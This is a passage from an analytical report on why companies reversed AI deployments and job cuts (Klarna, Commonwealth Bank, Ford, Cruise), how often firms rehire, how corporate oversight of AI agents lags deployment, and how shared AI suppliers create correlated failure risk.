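Klarna also had financial reasons to cut staff and to publicise the cuts. It had faced steep losses at the start of 2023, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it introduced the assistant, laid off workers and paused hiring. These pressures may explain why it went too far, but AI was more than an excuse, since the assistant was answering most of the chats. Klarna was probably right to give it the easy questions, but planning to do without people for the difficult ones was premature if the company had only averages to go on. The mistake may have been fairly cheap to correct because, as Sacra points out, using agents who log in on demand lets Klarna add people at busy times without rebuilding a large permanent department.

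### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank's main evidence was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

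Even if that figure was correct, it was weak support for cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours. For 2,000 calls to fill those hours, each would have to take about 51 minutes. If a call takes ten minutes, the bot was saving the work of about nine people. The number would be higher if each call also created a lot of other work for staff, but the bank would have needed to show this.

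The union disputed the figure too. Its members said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. In August the union took the bank to the workplace relations tribunal.

The bank reversed the job cuts on 21 August. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 employees choose between staying in their jobs, moving to another role and leaving. Reversing the cuts did not require withdrawing the bot, which may have handled simple questions well even though the bank misjudged how much work was left.

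A bank spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) explained the decision by saying that AI was making it easier and faster for customers to get help. The bank did not mention other banks in that explanation or in its later apology. In The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs". The bank was cutting another 45 roles at the same time without attributing them to the bot, which suggests that it wanted to save money anyway. But it was using a bot, so AI was not purely a pretext.

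This is the most clearly premature of the four decisions. Counting calls for another two months would have cost the bank two months' pay for 45 people. Its own staff could already have provided the evidence that led it to reverse the decision.

### Ford's automated quality checks

In June 2026 Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had relied too heavily on automated quality systems. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said in TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* that the company had "mistakenly" thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and giving it Ford's design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Over three years Ford had brought in 350 veteran engineers, who now lead design reviews, train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools.

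Many headlines said Ford had rehired people replaced by AI, but the details are less clear. TTNews describes many of the 350 specialists as former employees and others as coming from suppliers. *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) reproduces a later statement in which Ford said it had added more than 350 specialists through "internal promotions or new talent". An article on the company's own website (Ford, 2026) mentions roughly 300 hires and no failure of AI.

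According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), experienced workers had left before passing on their knowledge, and Poon was vague about why. Ford had cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. It may have let some of the engineers go in ordinary cost-cutting and then expected its software to make up for the missing expertise. That would be a serious misjudgement of AI, but a different one from dismissing people because a system seemed able to do their work.

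The AI tools that disappointed Ford were also separate from its assembly-line cameras. Poon was talking about AI that worked from design requirements. The camera system uses smartphones to photograph parts as workers fit them, and software to check the pictures. MVPro Media dates its rollout to early 2024. Ford began hiring engineers around 2023, so a failure of that rollout cannot have prompted the hiring.

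Ford has kept expanding its use of the cameras. WardsAuto (2026) reports that the system, which uses IBM's technology, had performed 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems, or one for every 375 inspections. For the 2026 Expedition, Ford's Kentucky Truck Plant added 203 human inspectors and used six times as many AI inspection tools as it had for the previous year's launch. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the cameras were in 33 plants worldwide by June 2026.

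Ford rose from 10th to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey of new-car quality, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. Executives gave the veteran engineers much of the credit, but Ford had also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing in 2023, replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Infotainment improved the most, and Ford attributes that to better software. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford was still recalling more vehicles than any other US carmaker.

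Neither Poon nor Ford's other executives said the company had automated its checks because competitors did. Detroit's carmakers have together cut more than 20,000 white-collar jobs. They may have copied one another, as Japanese companies did in the 1990s, or they may all have needed to save money. Losses followed by gains fit the argument that early investment pays later, but they fit equally well with a company making a mistake and then fixing it. If the engineers' knowledge was essential to the tools, Ford could have avoided some of the losses by keeping more engineers from the start.

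### Cruise's driverless cars

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. By January 2023, it and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, were running cars without a safety driver behind the wheel. Fortune (2023) was already reporting that such cars had stalled in traffic and swerved into the wrong lane. One man saw a Cruise car make a mistake at an intersection and stayed to watch. Within minutes, two more turned left into the same bike lane. Cars that run the same software can share a fault, so adding more of them can make the same error happen more often.

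Cruise and Waymo both wanted to expand. In July 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, promised investors "several times this scale within the next six months" (Michigan Public, 2023). By August, California had allowed Cruise to run around 300 cars throughout San Francisco, while Waymo ran about 100.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, did not detect that she was underneath, and began to pull over, according to Fortune (2024). The car dragged her about 20 feet, and she was seriously injured. Regulators alleged that Cruise had withheld important details, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew the company's permit before the end of the month. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

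Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's staff had not deliberately misled regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the causes the firm identified instead, including a failure of leadership, poor internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude. The reversal was therefore partly a response to how Cruise handled the accident. Cruise might have kept its permit if it had given regulators a full account at once.

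Rivalry is much easier to document here than imitation. Dozens of companies were competing to run driverless taxis, and Cruise was trying to extend its lead in size, which resembles the race to be first described earlier. GM's part in the decision is harder to judge. The law professor Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. The report therefore would not reveal whether GM's directors pressed for speed because of what other carmakers were doing.

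Waymo offered the same service as Cruise in the same city, did not have to stop, and has since expanded to other cities. Its clean record during Cruise's last two months is weak evidence that its cars were safer. If Cruise ran 300 cars for two months, it had one such accident in 600 car-months. Waymo would have had only 200 car-months in that time, so even if its cars were just as dangerous, it had about a 72% chance of avoiding a similar accident. Its longer record since then is better evidence that the technology could work and that Cruise's version, or its management, was the problem.

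The mistakes people had seen by January 2023 were a reason to grow slowly, even though they did not predict this accident. A smaller fleet would have given Cruise time to find faults while exposing fewer people to them. The expansion was more clearly premature for the public than for Cruise, because pedestrians bore much of the risk and had no say in the decision.

### Months from deployment to reversal

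| Company | Start | Reversal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Assistant goes live, January 2024 | Return to human service for some customers, mid-2025 | About 17 months |
| Commonwealth Bank | Job cuts announced, July 2025 | Job cuts withdrawn, 21 August 2025 | About 1 month |
| Ford | Gradual, with no single date | 350 engineers hired or promoted, about 2023 to 2026 | Unclear |
| Cruise | Permission for about 300 cars, by August 2023 | Permit withdrawn, October 2023 | About 2 months |
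| McDonald's | Test of automated ordering begins, 2021 | Test ends, July 2024 | About 3 years |

The intervals depend heavily on the starting date. Cruise was running cars without safety drivers by January 2023, and counting from then gives at least nine months instead of two.

Reversals also depend on how quickly a failure becomes visible. Commonwealth Bank's staff knew at once that calls were still coming in, and Cruise's accident was immediately obvious. Klarna's first results were good, and the quality of its service probably declined more gradually. In models of learning from others, a mistake ends sooner when results are fast and clear, and these cases follow that pattern. The two fastest reversals, at Commonwealth Bank and Cruise, might have taken longer if a union and a regulator, respectively, had not intervened.

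McDonald's tested automated drive-through ordering with IBM for three years, extending it to more than 100 US restaurants before ending the test. This reversal is hard to classify. A careful company should stop a trial that disappoints, but a test this long with paying customers is close to a deployment. Whether it was premature depends on whether McDonald's kept expanding it after the results turned poor.

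### What the news leaves out

Journalists are more likely to cover a reversal than a system that works. Suppose 1,000 companies deploy an AI agent and 100 of them later withdraw it. If journalists cover half of the reversals but only 1% of the other 900 deployments, they will write about 50 reversals and 9 deployments that lasted. About 85% of the stories would describe a reversal, although only 10% of the deployments were reversed. Readers can therefore use famous cases to learn how a deployment goes wrong, but not to estimate how often deployments do.

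The reversals that become known are also unusual. Commonwealth Bank's staff had a union that could publicly challenge the bank's call figures. At a company without a union, managers might have quietly hired people again a few months later without anyone outside knowing.

News reports can also oversimplify a case. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry on Ford, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), has an AI-generated summary stating that Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI systems, which is a stronger claim than Ford's executives made. A researcher who counts such entries would record a replacement followed by a rehiring, although some of the 350 were promotions. News coverage of Cruise had a similar problem. Luu, who wrote notes on the law firm's report, read five news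 stories about it and concluded that the writers of four had probably not read the report.

Motives are the hardest part of these cases to establish. None of the companies said publicly that it was following rivals, but a company that was would have little reason to say so. If companies that copy others admit it 5% of the time, and Klarna, Commonwealth Bank, Ford and Cruise had all been copying, there would still be an 81% chance that none of them would admit it. Their silence is therefore almost no evidence against herding. Klarna's case does provide some evidence against it, because Klarna moved early and wanted to be first.

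To find out whether copying leads to reversals, researchers would have to record each company's evidence and motives when it deploys a system, before anyone knows which systems will make the news.

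## How often and how soon companies rehire

Several firms have tried to measure how often companies reverse AI job cuts, which famous cases cannot show. Their results range from 5% to 68%. Much of the gap exists because the firms count different things, although some of the figures also contradict one another.

### Companies, jobs and people

Suppose 100 insurers each replace ten claims handlers with an AI agent. Later, 32 of the insurers each hire three people to refill some of those jobs, and one of the three is a handler the insurer had dismissed. So 32% of the insurers have rehired, but they have refilled less than 10% of the jobs, and about 3% of the dismissed handlers have gone back.

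Three of the main sources are surveys of managers: Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* and Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). SHL surveyed workers instead, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes the survey's method. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* reports that Visier examined the records of 142 companies with 2.4 million employees.

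| Sponsor | Source of the figure | Share of what | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals, February 2026 | Companies that cut jobs because of AI | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the jobs | Help for dismissed workers, planning software |
| Robert Half | More than 2,000 US hiring managers, 2026 | Managers whose organisations cut jobs after introducing AI | 29% to 32% restored the same or similar jobs | Recruitment and temporary staff |
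| Orgvue | 300 US HR managers, September 2025 | Organisations that cut jobs to gain savings from AI | 32% rehired | Planning software |
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults, June and July 2026 | All respondents | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said AI had replaced them and their employer had asked them back | Tests of employees' abilities |
| Visier | Company records, published in November 2025 | Everyone laid off, for any reason | 5.3% returned to the same employer | Workforce data software |

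All five sponsors sell something to employers who regret a layoff or want to avoid one. Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era* gives its rehiring figure on the same page as a finding that 67% of managers are more likely to turn to a staffing firm for help with AI-related hiring. In Careerminds' survey, 31% of organisations said that AI redundancies had cost more than they saved, and another 42% had broken even, but Careerminds announced the first figure as 75%.

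### Which figures are believable

Careerminds' figure is twice as high as Robert Half's, although its stricter criterion should make it lower. Careerminds counted only companies that had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs, while Robert Half counted companies that had restored any position.

Robert Half's figure is more plausible. Orgvue got almost the same result from a different sample, and Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* gives 34% for Canada, from another Robert Half survey. Careerminds' respondents seem unusual. Nearly 79% attributed their recent layoffs to technology such as AI, whereas 74% of the organisations in Orgvue's survey gave economic conditions or restructuring as the main reason for theirs. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in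 which US employers blamed AI for about 21% of the job cuts they announced in 2026.

HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs* reports that Careerminds also collected its 600 answers in three days. Careerminds probably used an online panel, which would raise the problem of impostors described earlier. Its published cost percentages fit a base of about 472 people, roughly the 79% who blamed technology.

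SHL's figure cannot be literally true. The United States has more than 160 million employed people, so 19% would mean that AI had replaced about 30 million of them and their employers had then asked them back. *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) reports Challenger's totals for announced job cuts attributed to AI as 54,836 in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. Cuts that companies never announced or explained cannot account for a gap this large. Some respondents may have been thinking of a lost task rather than a lost job. SHL also counted invitations to return, whether or not people accepted, and left out anyone still unemployed.

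The headline of Hong's article also wrongly applies the 19% figure to US workers whom AI has replaced. The figure is a share of all American respondents, most of whom AI had presumably never replaced.

Visier's data do not depend on anyone's memory, but they cover layoffs of every kind. The share of laid-off workers who return has been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent rise that Visier cannot explain. This pattern does not rule out frequent reversals of AI layoffs. Suppose AI causes 5% of layoffs, close to the share US employers attributed to it in 2025. If 30% of those workers return, along with 5% of other laid-off workers, the overall rate is only 6.25%. Visier's figure also leaves out any job that a company refills with someone new.

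The most reasonable estimate is that about a third of companies that cut jobs for AI have restored at least some of them. This is a small share of all companies, because most made no such cuts. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) mentions a Gartner survey in which only 20% of 321 customer-service leaders had reduced staff because of AI. If a third of those leaders later rehired, they would make up about 7% of everyone surveyed.

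### Where the 55% comes from

Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports a survey of 1,163 senior leaders that the research firm Vitreous World ran in February and March 2025. Of these leaders, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. This seems to be the source of the claim, often repeated in articles about rehiring, that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI.

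So the 55% is about 21% of all the leaders surveyed. Those leaders don't necessarily wish their companies had dismissed nobody, since some may think only that the wrong people were dismissed. The figure doesn't measure rehiring, and it concerns AI systems from early 2025 or before.

The consulting firm Forrester used a 55% figure in its late-2025 predictions. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* presents Forrester's and Orgvue's research as two separate signs of regret, while Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, credits only Forrester. Forrester probably took the number from Orgvue, because both report the same percentage for the same group. Anyone who counts both is making the same mistake as a board that counts a copied deployment as another trial.

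Several forecasts circulate alongside the surveys:

- Forrester's *Predictions 2026* expected companies to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI.
- In February 2026, Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had cut customer-service staff because of AI would refill the jobs under new titles by 2027.
- In October 2026, Gartner predicted that companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI by 2029. According to SmarterArticles, one of its analysts put the figure closer to 40% for large enterprises.

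These are predictions about layoffs, companies and employees respectively, so the lower number in October does not mean that Gartner had become less pessimistic about AI. The forecasts also fit poorly with Careerminds' survey. Even if every company in its two groups had refilled the minimum, the average company would already have refilled

0.327 × 25% + 0.356 × 50% ≈ 26%

of its jobs by February 2026. That is almost the share of employees Gartner expects companies to rehire by 2029, which is another reason to suspect that Careerminds' figure is too high.

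### Have the jobs come back?

If companies were generally reversing their AI job cuts, employment should be recovering in the kinds of work where they cut the most jobs, such as call centres. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call centre employment at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. (Visier's rehiring rate is also 5.3%, by coincidence.) Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009.

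This figure is net of rehiring, so call centres could have cut 5.3% of their jobs and refilled none, or cut 10.6% and refilled half. Rehiring may therefore be common, but there has not been enough of it to stop the decline. Challenger's total for job cuts attributed to AI was also more than twice as high in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

Many of the lost jobs may not have involved a dismissal. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring in the US rather than raising unemployment. A survey of rehiring after layoffs would miss a company that froze hiring and later resumed it.

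### What the timing could reveal

The timing of rehiring could help explain why companies do it. If companies are herding, each should be more likely to rehire after the companies it watches have done so, even when its own AI system performs as well as before. If companies learn independently, each should rehire after its own bad results with AI. If AI was only a pretext for ordinary job cuts, companies should rehire when demand for their products recovers, whatever happens to the AI.

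A cluster of reversals does not by itself show herding. Suppose 100 insurers deploy agents in January, when a new model comes out, and each takes five to seven months to notice that service has got worse. They will all start rehiring between June and August, even if none of them knows what the others are doing. Companies can also have good reasons to follow others in abandoning agents, as in the models of sudden exit.

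Careerminds gives the only figures on how soon companies rehired. It reports that 52.1% rehired within six months of the layoffs and "a further" 17.8% within three. If the two groups do not overlap, about 70% rehired within six months. Another 2.1% took more than a year.

The survey covered companies that had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so it was bound to find mostly quick reversals. A company that took 17 months to change course, as Klarna did, would probably not appear as a reversal. But if many companies did discover within six months that they needed people back, a six-month trial could have revealed this before they dismissed anyone. In Orgvue's 2026 survey, 23% of companies that had made layoffs said they had relied on general assumptions about AI's abilities instead of analyzing particular roles.

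Robert Half asked managers why they had restored positions, and they could give more than one reason. Hong reports that 40% cited knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 38% said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than expected. These answers are consistent with companies learning from their own results. The variation TechSpot reports between departments, from 44% in finance to 32% in technology, is too, though demand for different kinds of work may also have varied.

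Thirty-nine percent of the managers gave increased business demand as a reason for rehiring. This is what we would expect if AI was a cover story for the layoffs, but a company whose AI works well may also need more people when its sales grow. The other 61% did not mention demand, which suggests that recovering sales do not explain most of the rehiring. But their answers may not be entirely candid, because a manager who blamed AI for the layoffs may find it easier to blame AI for the rehiring too.

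Other evidence also suggests that cover stories are common. In Orgvue's 2026 survey, 69% of HR leaders said employers were using AI to justify a broader range of changes. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes weekly conversations with clients whose chief executives wanted to replace staff with AI. Nine times out of ten, the client had no mature AI application to do the work and had not started on one.

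None of these surveys mentions a question about whether other companies' reversals influenced the decision to rehire, so they provide no direct evidence of herding. The slight rise in Visier's data does not look like a sudden mass exit, but AI layoffs were too small a share of the total for one to be obvious. Company records could show the month each company rehired, but to detect herding, researchers would also need to know when each company deployed AI, how well the system worked, how the company's sales changed and which other companies it was watching.

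### Lower pay and work abroad

Forrester predicted that when companies reversed job cuts, the jobs would return "offshore or at lower wages". The headline of Stan's article presents this forecast as fact, stating that employers are paying rehired workers less. Gartner expects rehiring to cost companies more. In SHL's survey, only 8% of the workers who said AI had replaced them would refuse to return, but 51% would want a substantial pay rise first. Employers may not have met that demand.

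Both forecasts could be right, because a company can pay more to recover an expert while sending routine work to a cheaper country. Suppose an insurer replaces ten claims handlers, who each earn $50,000 a year, with an AI agent, then rehires them after six months with a 10% pay rise. It saves $250,000 in wages. If severance and recruitment cost $15,000 per person, $100,000 is left, which the pay rises use up in two years. If the insurer instead hires ten people abroad at half the original pay, it saves $250,000 every year. The AI agent has failed in both cases, but the insurer may still consider the layoffs a success in the second.

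Some companies may be moving work abroad after an AI system fails. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment was still growing rapidly. Revelio Labs found a decline, but its figure is a worldwide total, which can fall even while jobs move abroad. Neither source establishes that companies moved the work because an AI system had failed, and they may have done so anyway to save money.

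Such a reversal would be hard to detect. Visier's records would count it as a rehiring only if the same person came back, and a new job title could hide it from anyone comparing lists of positions. Forrester warned of "ghost workers", low-paid people who do work that companies credit to AI, citing Amazon's checkout-free shopping technology, which relied heavily on remote workers in India. A rival that saw only the lower costs might conclude that the AI worked and deploy a similar system without the people it depended on.

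## Oversight and failures in companies that deploy AI agents

A company can rehire its staff after a failed deployment, but by then the agent may already have harmed customers. The amount of harm depends on the company's oversight, which includes its tests before deployment, its monitoring afterwards and its ability to stop the agent. Surveys from 2026 give good evidence that oversight lags behind deployment, but the evidence that companies neglect it because they are copying rivals is much weaker.

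### What executives report

For its report *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 2,000 chief information officers, chief technology officers and similar executives with Oxford Economics between January and April 2026. AI adoption was outpacing governance at 77% of their organisations. Only 11% of the executives felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy over the next year, although 80% had instructions from their chief executive to transform the organisation. Seventy percent said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

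"Completely prepared" is a demanding standard, so the other 89% could include executives who felt nearly ready. IBM also sells governance tools, and the report recommends building controls into AI systems instead of relying on committees.

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a survey of 500 leaders at large US technology companies, 78% of whom said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks. When asked about priorities, 85% chose speed to market, with risks managed along the way, and 15% chose exhaustive vetting before launch. A company that ran a six-month trial and then launched with careful monitoring would not clearly fit either option. Half of the leaders said their AI governance leaders could halt an important project on their own authority.

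### Counting incidents

The organisations in IBM's survey had an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year. IBM's press release (2026) defines an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that required human correction. About 17% of incidents, or nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain. Of these severe incidents, 37% exposed data or breached security and 33% caused failures to spread through other systems.

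These are very large organisations, with average revenue of $14.4 billion. They expected to have 1,661 agents each by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, so they already had about 1,200. That works out at one incident a year for every 22 agents.

The true number of mistakes must be much higher than 54. According to IBM, each agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. At 100 a day, 1,200 agents would make about 44 million decisions a year, and 54 incidents would mean one for roughly every 800,000 decisions. IBM's definition is broad enough to include a wrong figure in a letter that an employee had to correct, so organisations cannot have been counting everything it covers. The 54 are probably the incidents that senior technology staff heard about.

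IBM also reports that where governance was weak, incidents rose in proportion to the number of agents. Doubling the agents would then double the incidents without making each agent riskier. If haste were making oversight worse, incidents should rise faster than the number of agents.

Organisations that built controls into their systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, and deployed 16 times as many agents. If both comparisons cover the same organisations, the first group had about one twenty-first as many incidents per agent. Better controls are unlikely to explain all of this difference. The two groups may have used agents for different work or counted them differently. IBM also warns against treating the associations it found as proof of cause.

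### What auditors and regulators found

ISACA (2026), an association that sells qualifications in AI auditing, polled more than 3,400 specialists in auditing, security and related fields. Only 36% said that people approve most AI actions in advance. The lack of advance approval makes the ability to stop autonomous agents more important, though it is not necessarily a failing. Yet 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, although some may have had colleagues who knew. A more worrying ISACA result is that only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly.

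Regulators have less to gain from an alarming result. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of the largest ones in late 2025. It found that checks on AI systems often lagged behind deployment and that many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess agents. Few organisations continuously monitored their systems for declining performance, and boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. APRA did not publish how many organisations had each problem, so its review does not show how common these weaknesses are at large institutions.

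British financial firms also rely on vendors' assurances. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the results of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. While 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, only 24% had deep knowledge of systems from outside suppliers, for which 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Yet 23 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had no public information about third-party testing, and the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Vendors may tell customers more in private, but customers can't easily check it.

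At meetings in late 2025, the Bank of England heard that cautious risk departments and traditional methods of checking models were slowing deployment at some British firms, according to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026). A company can have both slow official checks and poor oversight, because teams may avoid the checks altogether. In IBM's survey, more than two thirds of executives said business units bypassed the IT department to adopt AI.

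### Is imitation to blame?

None of these surveys compares how much fast and slow adopters spend on oversight. In EY's survey, 79% of leaders planned to invest more in AI for cybersecurity, which counts against the idea that companies are simply cutting safety budgets. But spending per agent can fall even when the total budget grows. If an insurer spends 50% more on testing while tripling its number of agents, it spends half as much on testing each one.

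Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of pressure from rivals. Trend Micro, which sells AI security, surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers, and 67% said they had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described their concerns as "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand.

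This suggests that competition sometimes weakens oversight, but the figure combines pressure from competitors with demand from inside the company. Even the pressure from competitors could come from rivalry rather than imitation.

Oversight could also lag without any outside pressure. Companies can buy an agent in a day but may need months to train auditors. Agents have improved so quickly that checks designed for older software may no longer be adequate. APRA found that organisations tended to treat AI as just another technology, which suggests that they misunderstood the risks rather than chose to accept them.

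In the European experiment described earlier, a random half of firms learned how many of their peers had invested in AI. Researchers could extend it by asking all the firms, a year later, how long they had tested their agents and whether they had practised shutting them down. If the informed firms had deployed more agents but tested each one less, their peers' example would be the likely cause.

### Ten firms and one system

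Companies that copy one another may also choose the same supplier, which affects how failures are distributed even if every company's oversight is good. Suppose ten insurers each have a 5% chance of a serious agent failure in any year. If their systems are separate and fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them fail is

*P*(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* insurers from ten. Adding up the results for five to ten failures gives 0.0064%, or about one year in 16,000. If all ten insurers depend on one system that fails as a whole, they all fail together in 5% of years.

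| | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.0064% | 5% |

The average number of failures is the same, and years without any failure are more common with the shared system. The danger lies in the years when it fails, because all ten insurers will then be competing for the same temporary claims handlers, whom a single insurer could hire if only its own agent broke down.

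Suppose there are enough temporary staff to cover two insurers. With separate systems, an average of 0.013 insurers a year would have a failure and no cover. With a shared system, eight insurers would be in that position in one year out of 20, an average of 0.4 a year. That is about 30 times as many, although no insurer is more likely to have a failure.

This matters even if the systems are not identical. If each insurer's total risk is still 5%, but one percentage point of it comes from a shared component such as a cloud service, the chance that five or more fail together is about 1%, more than 150 times the figure for independent systems.

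Sharing AI suppliers is already common in British finance. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important in 2026, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight. In the 2024 survey, the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named and 73% of the cloud providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). Firms may have chosen these suppliers independently because they were the best, but that doesn't reduce the risk of the firms failing together.

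European Central Bank research found that the same AI technology could expose institutions to common risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a single outage could stop both a bank's fraud checks and an insurer's claims agent.

Using several suppliers protects a company against one supplier's outage, but less against errors that the suppliers' models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models' answers to the same questions and found substantial agreement even when both models were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models had more strongly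 correlated errors. These models are now old. If the pattern still holds, better models would fail less often, but a larger share of their failures would coincide.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examined AI agents in simulated financial markets. When the agents received information designed to mislead them, tracking errors were five to seven times as large as those in markets with only random traders, because the agents made the same mistakes together. Adding models from more providers did not address what the study identifies as the main cause, the assumptions the models share.

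### What a shared supplier can do better

Sharing a supplier also has advantages. If ten insurers each spend $100,000 testing separate systems, a supplier serving all ten could spend $1 million testing one. The supplier can also fix a flaw for all ten after one insurer finds it, whereas insurers with separate systems may each have to find their own flaws.

Suppose the better testing cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1% a year. Each insurer is then safer with the shared system, and the average number of failures falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. But all ten insurers now fail together in 1% of years, and the average number of failures without cover is 0.08 a year, about six times as high as with separate systems. To match the separate systems on failures without cover, the supplier would have to reduce the chance of failure to about 0.16%. Whether sharing is better therefore depends on how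 much worse a failure is when nobody can step in.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a formal version of this conflict. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan question broader claims about the dangers of using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. They argue that a quick comparison with planting a single crop is not enough to show that the practice is bad, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, for example by every employer or lender. Their argument concerns the fairness and quality of decisions about people, so it gives little reassurance about an outage that stops every insurer's claims agent.

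Companies can keep some of the advantages and reduce the danger. A supplier could send an update to one insurer first and wait before sending it to the others, so that a bad update would not reach all ten at once. Each insurer could also keep enough staff to handle urgent claims by hand. APRA found that few organisations had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would replace a critical AI provider.

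A regulator can also inspect one supplier more easily than ten separate systems. Britain's Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers to finance, and regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". These companies run much of the computing, but the list excludes developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models many agents use.

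### What insurers will cover

Shared systems also make AI failures harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers each of the ten firms for $1 million. Claims would average $500,000 a year whether the firms use separate systems or share one, so the insurer would charge each firm at least $50,000 a year. Claims would exceed $2 million in only about 1% of years if the systems were separate, but a shared system would make all ten firms claim at once in 5% of years, and the insurer would need $10 million available to pay them.

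Some insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that one of these removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies including those that protect directors and officers, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Directors with such a policy would have more to lose personally from a failed deployment, even if every rival had made the same mistake.

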